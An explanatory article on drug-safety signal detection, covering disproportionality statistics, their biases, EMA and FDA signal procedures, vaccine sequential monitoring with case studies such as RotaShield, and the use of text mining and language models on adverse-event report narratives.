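According to EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), each report belongs in only one of the four cells, even if it lists several drugs or events. Analysts normally count only the drugs that the reporter suspects of causing the event, not the others the patient was taking.

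The antibiotic accounts for 1% of all reports. If it had no link with hearing loss, it should also account for about 1% of the 220 hearing loss reports, which gives an expected count of 2.2 (1,000 × 220 ÷ 100,000). The database has 20 such reports, about nine times as many.

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) turned this comparison into a screening rule for the UK's Yellow Card database. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of the reports on other drugs. Hearing loss makes up 2% of the antibiotic's reports and about 0.2% of the others, so the PRR is 9.9. They flagged a pair if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from the pattern expected if drug and event were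 unrelated, and is about 146 for the antibiotic and hearing loss.

Three other statistics are in common use. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* attributes the reporting odds ratio (ROR) to Rothman and colleagues, the method behind the information component (IC) to Bate and colleagues, and the method behind the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) to DuMouchel. The ROR compares odds instead of shares and is close to the PRR when the event is rare. The IC is a base-2 logarithm, so 0 means a pair has as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many reports relative to that expectation.

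In the table below, O is the observed count and E is the expected count. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds in the table as the usual ones.

| Statistic | Formula | Usual threshold | Antibiotic and hearing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 and 3 reports; or lower bound above 1 and 3 to 5 reports | 9.9 (6.3 to 15.6) |
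| ROR | (a × d) ÷ (b × c) | Lower bound above 1 and 3 to 5 reports | 10.1 (6.3 to 16.0) |
| IC | log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] | Lower bound above 0 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.4) |
| EBGM | Average of the plausible ratios, after shrinkage | Lower bound (EB05) at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. For the PRR, the lower bound is the PRR divided by e^(1.96s) and the upper bound is the PRR multiplied by it, where s = √(1/a + 1/c − 1/(a + b) − 1/(c + d)), which is 0.23 here. The ROR interval is calculated the same way, but with s = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives the lower bound of the IC as IC − 3.3 ÷ √(O + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (O + 0.5)^1.5. With 20 reports, this is 2.92 − 0.73 − 0.02, or about 2.2.

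The antibiotic passes every test that this table allows, but a PRR of 9.9 doesn't mean that it makes hearing loss ten times as likely, because the table doesn't include the number of patients treated. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, comparisons of such ratios with relative risks from epidemiological studies found a moderate to weak match, and only for some kinds of reaction. EMA's 2006 guideline therefore calls a pair that passes the thresholds a "signal of disproportionate reporting", to distinguish it from a signal that someone has assessed medically. A shorter name is "flagged pair".

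### One report where 0.02 was expected

A rarely used drug might appear in only 10 of the 100,000 reports in a database, and an event in 200. The expected number of reports mentioning both is then 0.02, so a single such report is 50 times as many as expected.

| | 20 reports, 2.2 expected | 1 report, 0.02 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ expected | 9.1 | 50 |
| Lower bound of PRR | 6.3 | 7.8 |
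| IC | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Lower bound of IC | 2.2 | −2.3 |

In the first two rows, the single report looks like the more alarming case. Even the PRR's lower bound is higher for one report than for twenty, because the interval formula is unreliable when counts are this small. The single report's chi-squared is about 48, far above the threshold of 4. Under the PRR rules, only the three-report minimum keeps software from flagging a pair based on one person's illness.

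The IC instead handles the problem by adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts. With 20 reports, this lowers the ratio only slightly, from 9.1 to 7.6 (20.5 ÷ 2.7). With one report, the added half is much larger than the 0.02 expected, and the ratio falls from 50 to 2.9 (1.5 ÷ 0.52). The lower bound of −2.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.2, so one report is compatible with the event being reported a fifth as often as expected. A second report would raise the lower bound to −0.3, and a third to 0.7, above the threshold.

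Shrinkage pulls extreme ratios towards 1 when little evidence supports them. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, recommend it because ratios for rare events vary widely by chance. They also argue that significance tests are inadequate by themselves. For example, if a pair had 11,000 reports and the expected count was 10,000, the excess would be highly statistically significant but only 10%.

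DuMouchel's method also shrinks the ratios, but it uses the database to determine how strongly. It assumes that each pair has an underlying ratio of observed to expected reports, and that the actual count varies by chance around the number this ratio predicts. The method fits a curve to all the pairs in the database to describe how common different underlying ratios are, then combines the curve with the count for one pair to get a range of plausible ratios for that pair. The EBGM is the geometric mean of this range, and the underlying ratio has a 95% chance of being above the EB05.

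The IC can be seen as a simple case of the same approach where the analyst fixes the curve beforehand. If most ratios in a database were close to 1, DuMouchel's method might be roughly equivalent to adding 2 to each count instead of 0.5. The antibiotic's ratio would then shrink from 9.1 to 5.2, and the single report's from 50 to 1.5.

Shrinkage delays the detection of real but very rare reactions, because it takes more reports for them to stand out. Regulators partly avoid this delay with a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that drugs are known to cause. EMA's reviewers look at reports of these events even without a statistical signal.

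### Masking by another drug or event

Each drug's reports are part of the comparison for every other drug, so many reports on one drug can hide a problem with another. Suppose lawyers advertise for clients who lost their hearing after taking a certain painkiller, and 3,000 reports on the painkiller arrive, 2,000 of which mention hearing loss. The other drugs in the antibiotic's table now have 2,200 hearing loss reports out of 102,000. The share of their reports that mention hearing loss rises from 0.2% to 2.2%, and the antibiotic's PRR drops from 9.9 to 0.93, although nothing about the antibiotic or its 20 patients has changed.

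A heavily reported side effect of the antibiotic itself can do the same. If another 9,000 people report that the antibiotic made them sick, the 20 hearing loss reports make up 0.2% of its reports instead of 2%, and the PRR falls to 0.99.

An analyst can suspect masking when one drug supplies most of the reports of an event, or one event most of the reports on a drug. The analyst can then remove the dominant reports and recalculate, which would restore the PRR to 9.9 in both examples. EMA leaves reports from lawsuits out of its calculations but still uses them when it evaluates a signal (Candore, 2016, *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*). But someone usually has to suspect a particular drug or event before removing its reports, so a low ratio is poor evidence that a drug is safe. It is even weaker evidence that a drug protects people, since doctors may report that event less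 often for that drug.

Disproportionality is also harder to detect for common events. Suppose heart attacks make up 5% of the reports on other drugs. A drug with 1,000 reports would then be expected to have about 50 heart attack reports, so 20 extra ones would raise its PRR only to 1.4. Twenty extra reports of hearing loss, a rarer event, would raise the PRR to about 11. Disproportionality is therefore best suited to rare conditions that are often caused by drugs, such as the dangerous heart rhythm torsade de pointes. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using health records to study cancers and heart disease.

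### Publicity

If a newspaper story about the antibiotic prompts 30 more people to report hearing loss, the count becomes 50 out of 1,030 and the PRR rises from 9.9 to 24. The effect can spread to similar drugs. After the statin cerivastatin was taken off the market over rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown), reports of the same condition increased for other statins.

This bias appears as a jump after a particular date, so the analyst should calculate the ratio at several points in time. If the PRR was already 9.9 before the story, publicity can't have created the pattern, though it may have exaggerated it. A PRR close to 1 before the story would make the later figure much less trustworthy. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found publicity to matter less for signal detection than researchers once feared.

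Publicity that brings in all kinds of reports on a drug distorts ratios less than it distorts raw counts, because it increases both a and b. But a ratio may also miss a real change. If a factory produces a faulty batch and patients report many different symptoms, no single event may stand out. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests also watching for sudden increases in a drug's total reports, but acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how well this works. A ratio calculated from all the reports since launch also responds slowly, because one bad month adds little to several years of data.

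### The illness being treated

Suppose doctors mainly prescribe the new antibiotic for meningitis, which can itself cause deafness. Patients taking it would then lose their hearing more often than the average patient in the database, even if the drug were harmless. This is called confounding by indication, and analysts can recognize it when the event is a known complication of the illness. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs, it flagged 481 pairs. In 63 of them (about 13%), the patients' underlying disease probably caused the event.

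Other medicines a patient takes can also confound the comparison. Many people with diabetes take ACE inhibitors for their blood pressure alongside drugs that lower their blood sugar, so ACE inhibitors can appear in a disproportionate number of reports of dangerously low blood sugar.

One correction is to compare the antibiotic only with other drugs for the same kind of illness. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tests a version of this by calculating the PRR within each therapeutic area. If hearing loss makes up 1.6% of the reports on other meningitis drugs, the antibiotic's PRR falls from 9.9 to 1.25, so most of the apparent danger disappears.

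But the danger may have been real, because some older antibiotics, such as gentamicin, damage hearing, and comparing a new drug with them could hide the same damage. Analysts can miss a cancer drug's harm to the heart in the same way if they compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, many of which also harm the heart. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check. If the results differ, the analyst has to find out whether the comparison drugs also cause the event.

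### Duplicates

Suppose the expected count for the migraine tablet and liver injury was 0.02. One report would give an IC with a lower bound of −2.3, but the four reports of the same woman's injury would raise it to 1.3, enough for software to flag the pair. Neither shrinkage nor a three-report minimum would prevent this, because both treat the four reports as independent evidence.

Analysts need to remove duplicates before they calculate anything. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* (2026) started with 21.6 million records from the FDA's FAERS database and removed 3.4 million, or 16%, by keeping only the latest version of each numbered case. This handles follow-up reports that keep the original case number, but it would miss the woman's four reports if the FDA had given each a different number. Analysts should therefore also check by eye for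 duplicates in any flagged pair with only a few reports.

### Chance, when software tests every pair

Suppose software tests 100,000 pairs and none of the drugs causes any of the events. By chance, the lower bound of a 95% interval will be above 1 for about 2.5% of the pairs, which would produce some 2,500 false alarms. The real number depends on how many reports each pair has, but no cut-off eliminates false alarms entirely.

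A chance finding looks like a real one at first but tends to fade as more reports arrive. Shrinkage removes many of the chance findings that rest on small counts. Analysts can also require a smaller probability of error for each test, or limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* compares common methods in simulated databases and finds that a likelihood ratio test adapted for drug safety did best in almost all of them. Publicity and duplicate reports, as well as chance, affect real databases, so an advantage in simulations may not carry over.

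Experts have debated whether to correct at all, and Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) titled their paper *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?* A stricter test gives reviewers less work but can delay the discovery of a real reaction. It may be a bad choice for a regulator with staff to check the flagged pairs, but it makes much more sense for researchers who plan to publish a list of flagged pairs without checking them. Yet a review of 92 studies, cited by Cutroneo and colleagues, found that most had not dealt adequately with the problem of multiple comparisons.

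### How many known reactions the methods find

Researchers test these methods by checking whether they flag reactions that doctors already know about. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are known reactions.

PROTECT, a European research consortium, ran the largest comparison. It covered 220 products and 15 screening rules based on five statistics, in seven databases run by companies, a national regulator and international bodies. No rule was best everywhere. What a rule could achieve depended heavily on its thresholds and little on which statistic it used. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes that an organisation can choose whichever statistic is easiest to use and interpret, then set the threshold according to how many flagged pairs its staff can review.

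EMA had used the PRR but chose the ROR for its new system. Candore gives the results for EudraVigilance, where the known reactions came mostly from side effects listed in official product information. The last column is calculated from the precision.

| What is flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | Pairs to review per known reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR lower bound above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% | 9 |
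| ROR lower bound above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% | 7 |
| Designated medical events | 19.1% | 15.4% | 6 |
| Important events with a fatal case | 40.9% | 5.4% | 19 |

Statistical screening therefore missed more than half of the known reactions, which is a serious limitation. Most of the pairs it flagged were not on the list, but counting them all as false alarms is probably too harsh, because some could be real reactions that nobody had confirmed yet. The test could also make screening look better at finding new reactions than it is, because doctors may be more likely to recognise and report a reaction once it appears in the product information.

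The first two rows show that, for every 1,000 known reactions, raising the minimum from three reports to five would lose about 50 and save reviewers from checking roughly 1,400 pairs. EMA decided to require three reports for drugs under additional monitoring, which include many new ones, and five for the rest. Precision falls the longer a drug has been on the market, so extra effort is more useful in the early years.

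EMA left the threshold for the ROR's lower bound at 1. Raising it greatly reduced sensitivity and removed few false alarms. A higher threshold would also hide drugs that increase a common risk only modestly, as in the heart attack example.

Including designated medical events found known reactions that the ROR rule had missed. About 14% of the additional pairs were known reactions, roughly the same precision as the rule itself. For fatal events the figure was only about 2%, so reviewers would have to check more than 40 pairs to find one reaction. EMA still includes fatal events because the consequences of missing a reaction could be severe.

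EMA also calculates the ROR separately for different regions of the world. If doctors in one region use a drug differently or report more readily, a local problem may not show up in a worldwide figure. EMA says separate calculations consistently did better than stratification, which combines the regional results into one adjusted figure. Separate calculations may not help in a small database, where each region would have too few reports.

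In Candore's comparison, the whole package reduced the number of pairs highlighted for review from 134,396 to 74,707. The number of validated signals, which reviewers judged worth analysing further, rose from three to seven. He presents this as an increase of 133%, but a difference of four signals could easily be luck. The reduction in workload is more convincing, though reviewers still had more than 10,000 highlighted pairs for every validated signal, presumably because many were known reactions or had been checked before. In July 2026, EMA's *Signal management* page still referred companies and national regulators to the agency's guidance on these methods.

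Disproportionality methods can also find signals years before traditional manual review, according to *Reducing the noise*. In one retrospective comparison of five automated methods, the best was a version of the gamma-Poisson method, the family that includes the EBGM. It caught 87% of the reference signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the responsible committee began to investigate them. But a committee working at the time would have seen those pairs among many false alarms and might not have picked them out, so 15.8 months is closer to an upper limit on the time saved than to an estimate of it.

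Some published performance figures are much less informative. *Mining and evaluation of security alert signals of neuroprotective agents* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 1.00 for the PRR and ROR in a Chinese regional database, measured against the pairs flagged by the method behind the IC, which uses the same counts. The score means that the PRR and ROR flagged every pair the other method did, but all three could have missed the same real reactions.

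### Weak studies and the READUS-PV guideline

Anyone can download the FAERS data, pick a drug, fill in thousands of two-by-two tables and publish the pairs reported more often than expected, and many people now do. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a remarkable increase in such papers, most of which regulators never take up and later research never confirms. Common errors include claiming that the drug caused the event, calculating how often the event happens and ranking drugs by safety, although the data support none of these. A study of 100 randomly chosen papers found that many overstated their results in this way, especially in their abstracts. Critics call this habit "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

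Agreement between statistics calculated from the same table is not independent evidence, although running more of them is a popular way to make a result look stronger. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* (2026) treats a signal as confirmed only if the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM all flag it. This filters out some pairs with few reports, but publicity, duplicates or the patients' illness can distort all four statistics together because they come from the same reports.

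Published formulas can be wrong. *Safety assessment of laronidase* (2025), on a drug for a rare inherited disease, gives the EBGM as the observed count divided by the expected count, which leaves out the shrinkage the EBGM was invented to provide. For the single report where 0.02 was expected, this formula gives 50 with a lower bound of about 9, well above the usual threshold of 2. The paper's PRR and ROR rules would not have flagged that pair, however, because they require at least three reports.

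Some of this literature is good. *Post‐marketing safety of CGRP monoclonal antibodies and gepants* (2026) reviewed 30 such studies on newer migraine drugs and rated 14 of them high quality, seven moderate and nine low.

In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, it has 14 items that a paper should cover, plus four for the abstract. The guideline doesn't recommend how to conduct an analysis, so an author could follow every item and still choose a bad comparison group, though readers would spot the mistake more easily.

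*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) welcomes the guideline but calls its value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody had yet shown that papers that follow it are more often right. Adoption is uneven. The 2026 study of GLP-1 drugs included completed checklists and its code. A commentary from the same year criticized *Pemphigoid associated with quinolone antibiotics*, a FAERS study of a blistering skin disease, for not fully reporting how it handled duplicates, multiple testing or the choice of comparison drugs.

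The public FAERS files don't include the report narratives, and no checklist can supply them. Without them, an outsider who finds 20 reports of hearing loss after an antibiotic can't tell how many of the patients had meningitis or were going deaf before they took the drug.

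## Checking a signal and deciding what to do

Reviewers at a regulator can read those narratives, and after doing so they take most potential signals no further. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025 and passed 33 to the agency's safety committee, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

### The European procedure

Suppose EMA's software flags liver injury for the migraine tablet. A reviewer removes duplicate reports and checks whether the tablet's product information already mentions liver injury. The reviewer also counts the cases that support a link, such as those with plausible timing and no other obvious cause, and searches for related terms such as raised ALT. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) calls this step "validation", although it establishes only that the signal deserves more work.

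A second regulator then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm the signal, meaning that the safety committee should discuss it. For a drug with an EU-wide licence, the second regulator is the committee member responsible for that drug, and for most others it is a lead country. The regulator can decline to confirm the signal if another procedure already covers the problem or the evidence is too weak, but must give a reason.

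The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) first decides how urgent the signal is, and can widen the question to other drugs of the same class. If it wants a full assessment, the manufacturer normally gets two months to send its data, including trial results and a review of every case it knows of. PRAC then has two months to assess the data, and can ask for another round.

If EMA validated the liver signal on 1 March, the second regulator would have until 31 March, and PRAC could take it up in April. The company's data would arrive in June and PRAC would finish in August, more than five months after validation. Regulators can alert each other between meetings if patients are in immediate danger, and a company that learns of such a danger must tell them within three working days.

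PRAC can recommend anything from routine monitoring to a new study, a label change, a letter to doctors or a referral. A referral is a wider review that can end with the drug's withdrawal. The table shows what happened to the signals of 2025.

| Stage | Signals in 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Potential signals EMA reviewed** | **1,201** |
| Closed without validation | 894 |
| Still under review | 175 |
| Kept under monitoring | 99 |
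| Assessed by PRAC | 33 |
| **All signals PRAC assessed, including 27 from national authorities** | **60** |
| Change to the product information | 26 |
| Assessment unfinished at the end of the year | 21 |
| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Referral | 1 |

The 26 changes vary widely in importance. One concerned clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, and also led to a letter to health professionals. Another added eyelash growth to the label of the cancer drug afatinib. The referral concerned a live chikungunya vaccine, after elderly people needed hospital treatment.

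Screening EudraVigilance produced 68% of EMA's potential signals, and the scientific literature 27%. Under a pilot that began in 2018, makers of selected drugs had to search EudraVigilance themselves. They sent 61 standalone signal notifications in almost eight years, and regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The companies found more than these figures show, because they could also include a signal in a periodic report or an application to change the label. Still, the EU dropped the standalone notifications in August 2025, and companies now handle signals through their own procedures.

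### The FDA's procedure

At the FDA's drug centre, a signal goes to a team assembled for it, and one official makes the final decision. FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) sets the deadlines. The employee who notices a signal checks a central database to see whether colleagues are already working on it, and generally has 45 days to decide whether it needs an evaluation. At this stage, a rough count of reports, an estimate of how many people take the drug and a quick literature search may be enough, and one person can close the signal with a two- or three-sentence explanation.

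If the signal stays open, the team has six months to evaluate an "important potential risk", meaning one that could harm public health or change the balance of a drug's benefits and risks, and 12 months to evaluate any other potential risk. The official can extend either deadline by up to six months, for instance to wait for a company's data. An evaluation could therefore finish about 19 months after someone noticed the problem and still meet its deadline. In emergencies, the centre's leaders set the timetable.

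The team classifies the risk as identified, refuted or indeterminate. The last category is useful because a lack of evidence for a danger often doesn't rule it out. The FDA can also act on an indeterminate risk, for example by changing the label.

Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals. A drug goes on the list as soon as staff enter the signal in their tracking system. The list for January to March 2026 has 20 entries, including seizures with the ADHD drug Qelbree and discoloured semen with the arthritis drug Rinvoq. By 4 June, the agency had closed two without action and was still evaluating the other 18.

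Europe publishes PRAC's agendas, minutes and recommendations, so outsiders can follow the committee's reasoning. The FDA's quarterly list gives them an earlier warning but little explanation. Each entry has a product, a risk and usually one sentence on its status. The FDA archives each list once it has resolved all the signals on it.

### Sentinel and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The FDA can use Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems, to compare people who take the migraine tablet with similar people who don't. Each member keeps its patients' records on its own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends the members a program to run, and they normally return totals instead of individual records.

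Suppose Sentinel's records include 200,000 people who started the tablet and 200,000 similar people who started an older migraine drug. Within a month, 24 people in the first group and 8 in the second go into hospital with liver injury. The tablet's rate is three times as high, a difference of one extra injury per 12,500 users. A regulator can weigh that figure against the benefit of fewer migraines.

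The comparison also helps with the painkiller problem, since both groups of patients have migraines and probably take similar amounts of paracetamol. But analysts can't check this directly, because insurance records rarely include medicines bought without a prescription. The records can also contain wrong diagnoses, and even a huge network may have too few users of a new drug to study a rare injury.

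The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) does similar work for vaccines. The CDC set it up with several large health plans in 1990, and it now covers more than ten million people. Since the mid-2000s, its analysts have checked selected outcomes weekly after a new vaccine comes into use. In 2008 they found that giving toddlers a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, rather than giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection, caused about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 vaccinated.

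### Why weekly checks need a higher threshold

An analyst who tests the data once, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 5% risk. An analyst who repeats the test every week gets many chances to be fooled. With 50 checks on steadily accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 32%. (It would be 92% if each check used entirely new data.)

VSD analysts have often used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues designed for this problem. It sets one threshold for the whole surveillance period. At each check, the analyst compares O, the number of events so far, with E, the number expected without any effect of the vaccine. If O is larger than E, the test statistic is

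O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than no increase, using the size of increase that fits best. Older sequential tests required the analyst to choose a size in advance, such as a doubling, and could perform badly if the real increase was different.

Suppose a health plan expects one seizure every two weeks among newly vaccinated children and plans to stop after 20 weeks, by which time it expects 10 in total. A threshold of about 3.47 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

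| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Chance of at least this many, in a single test | MaxSPRT statistic | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 0.77 | No |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 2% | 2.30 | No |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 0.5% | 3.51 | Yes |

An ordinary 5% test would have raised the alarm by week 8. MaxSPRT would not have raised it until week 10, and more children may be vaccinated in the meantime. The disadvantage is greater near the end. In week 20, an analyst looking for the first time would need 16 seizures for an alarm, while one who had looked every week would need 20. The higher threshold is still reasonable, because nobody would seriously propose waiting 20 weeks for the first look.

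The threshold protects only against false signals that arise by chance. In January 2023, the CDC and FDA announced that monitoring in the Vaccine Safety Datalink had flagged a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine. Other large databases, including Medicare's, did not show the same increase. Analysts had compared the three weeks after vaccination with the following three, and an unusually low number of strokes in the later period could have made the number in the earlier period look high.

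### RotaShield

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus diarrhoea, on 31 August 1998. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. The difference was a possible sign of a problem, but it could easily have been due to chance.

By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine. The CDC published its analysis nine days later. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. At the normal rate for infants, 14 to 16 would develop the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than the CDC expected.

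But if doctors had reported only half of their cases, the true number would have been 22. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose. Coincidental cases would have been more evenly spread. Early figures from a California health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a link, though they included very few cases.

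The CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated. This was a good decision even though the evidence was weak, because American infants could wait a few months for a rotavirus vaccine at little risk, whereas intussusception can require emergency surgery. Confirmed cases in VAERS eventually reached about 100, but publicity had prompted many of the later reports.

In a 2001 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Murphy and colleagues from the CDC and state health departments compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The odds of the condition were about 22 times as high from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The team estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Kramarz and colleagues used the records of 463,277 children in ten health plans and estimated about one in 11,000. The two studies had different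 designs, so their rough agreement is strong evidence that the vaccine was responsible.

| Date | Event | Time since the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 1999 | VAERS has 15 reports | 10 months |
| 16 July 1999 | CDC recommends suspending use | 10½ months |
| 15 October 1999 | Manufacturer withdraws the vaccine, with early study results available | 13½ months |
| February 2001 | Murphy and colleagues publish their study | Almost 30 months |

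Weekly monitoring might have been faster. Davis and colleagues later ran a sequential test on past health-plan records, and it raised an alarm after only a few thousand doses. But they already knew which vaccine and illness to test, and an early alarm based on a handful of cases could just as well have been false.

The withdrawal also had a downside. Rotavirus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, nearly all in poor countries, where a risk of one in 10,000 would have been small compared with the lives saved. Replacement vaccines did not reach the market until the mid-2000s, after trials that each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to check for the same problem.

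### Suicidal thoughts and weight-loss drugs

PRAC began a review in July 2023 after Iceland's regulator sent it reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity. The committee had about 150 reports. As with RotaShield, the reports described a serious event soon after people started using a product. But depression is common in people with obesity, millions were taking these drugs, and the news coverage was intense.

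Studies of health records found no higher risk in these patients than in people on other treatments. In April 2024, nine months after starting its review, PRAC concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and left the product information unchanged. The FDA had also found no evidence of a causal link by January 2024, but said it could not rule out a small risk.

In the United States, the labels of the weight-loss versions already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a software company's guide to the database, reports that the warning was reversed after a meta-analysis of 91 trials covering 107,910 people. A meta-analysis of that size is good evidence against a large increase in suicidal thoughts, though it could still miss one extra case per 100,000 users.

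### How many signals lead to action, and how long it takes

The share of signals that lead to action depends heavily on which signals are counted. PRAC recommended label changes for 43% of the signals it assessed in 2025, but EMA had sent it fewer than 3% of the potential signals EMA reviewed. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* left out unfinished assessments and counted only signals that ended in a label change or in no action. Counted that way, PRAC's 2025 figure would be 68% (26 of 38).

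A 2022 paper in *The BMJ* by Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 603 potential signals from the US FDA's quarterly lists for 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved about 70% of them, and nearly 80% of those had led to action, usually a change to the label. The researchers then looked for evidence supporting the actions that followed signals from 2014 and 2015. They found published studies supporting fewer than a third of these actions, and no public Sentinel assessment supporting any. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, but Sentinel hasn't replaced reports as the basis for decisions.

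*Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review finding that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports. US law lets the agency add a warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", without specifying how much evidence is reasonable. Some warnings may therefore be precautions against risks that don't exist, so a high rate of action doesn't prove that most of the signals were real.

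The longest delays can come before a formal evaluation begins. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson studied 462 medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013, most often because of liver damage. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years and did not consistently shorten over the decades. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a first report rarely proves anything. Evaluations also take time, even for familiar drugs. The FDA listed severe allergic reactions to paracetamol (acetaminophen) as a potential signal for April to June 2025 and was still evaluating that signal in March 2026.

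## Reading report narratives with text mining and language models

The FDA receives thousands of drug reports a day, so reviewers usually open a narrative only after a coded term or an unusual count draws their attention to it. Software can process the text of every report as it arrives. The table shows the main tasks, using the woman with jaundice as an example.

| Task | What the software produces | For the jaundice report |
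|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Labels from a fixed list | "Serious", "liver injury" |
| Extracting facts | Values for separate fields | Age 58, jaundice on day nine, paracetamol |
| Matching | Reports that resemble this one | The manufacturer's report on the same woman |
| Clustering | Groups that nobody defined in advance | Jaundice in people who also take painkillers |
| Summarising | A short account | Two sentences for a reviewer with forty cases to read |

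### From keyword lists to language models

The simplest method is a list of keywords. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) applied one to 8,617 reports about catheters that pull blood clots out of arteries, taken from MAUDE, the FDA's device database. The list covered five kinds of problem in order of severity, and each matching report was counted only under the most severe, so a report of both a torn artery and a broken catheter counted as a torn artery. The keywords matched 6,491 reports and left the other quarter without a category.

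Anyone can see why a keyword rule classified a report as it did, which helps a regulator that has to defend a decision. But a simple search for "bleeding" also matches "no bleeding was seen" and misses "blood pooled around the vessel".

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same reports, without needing a predefined list, and treats each report as a mixture of the resulting topics. In a set of pilots' reports, "ice", "wing" and "frost" might form one topic, and "taxiway" and "hold short" another. An analyst still has to choose the number of topics and work out what each one means. The few earlier studies of aviation reports mostly used topic models, according to *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025).

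An encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers train it on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it on reports that people have labelled. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (2025) cites a 2020 study that used a small encoder to answer questions about ASRS reports. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) used two other kinds of neural network to infer from the narrative whether an aircraft was, say, climbing or landing. The ASRS form already has a box for the phase of flight, so this would add little to a complete report, but it could help with old or incomplete records.

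A large language model can follow written instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and answer in ordinary text. It doesn't need labelled reports for training, though researchers need some to check its answers. Aviation researchers are now trying such models too. For example, *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) uses one to extract safety knowledge, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses them to generate hazard scenarios from ASRS reports.

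### Device reports with 1,154 possible labels

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned and prompted models on the FDA's device reports. The models chose labels for each narrative from a list of 1,154, covering what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The average report has about nine labels. The team used 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023 for training and tested the models on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. Testing on later reports resembles real use and makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers.

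The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

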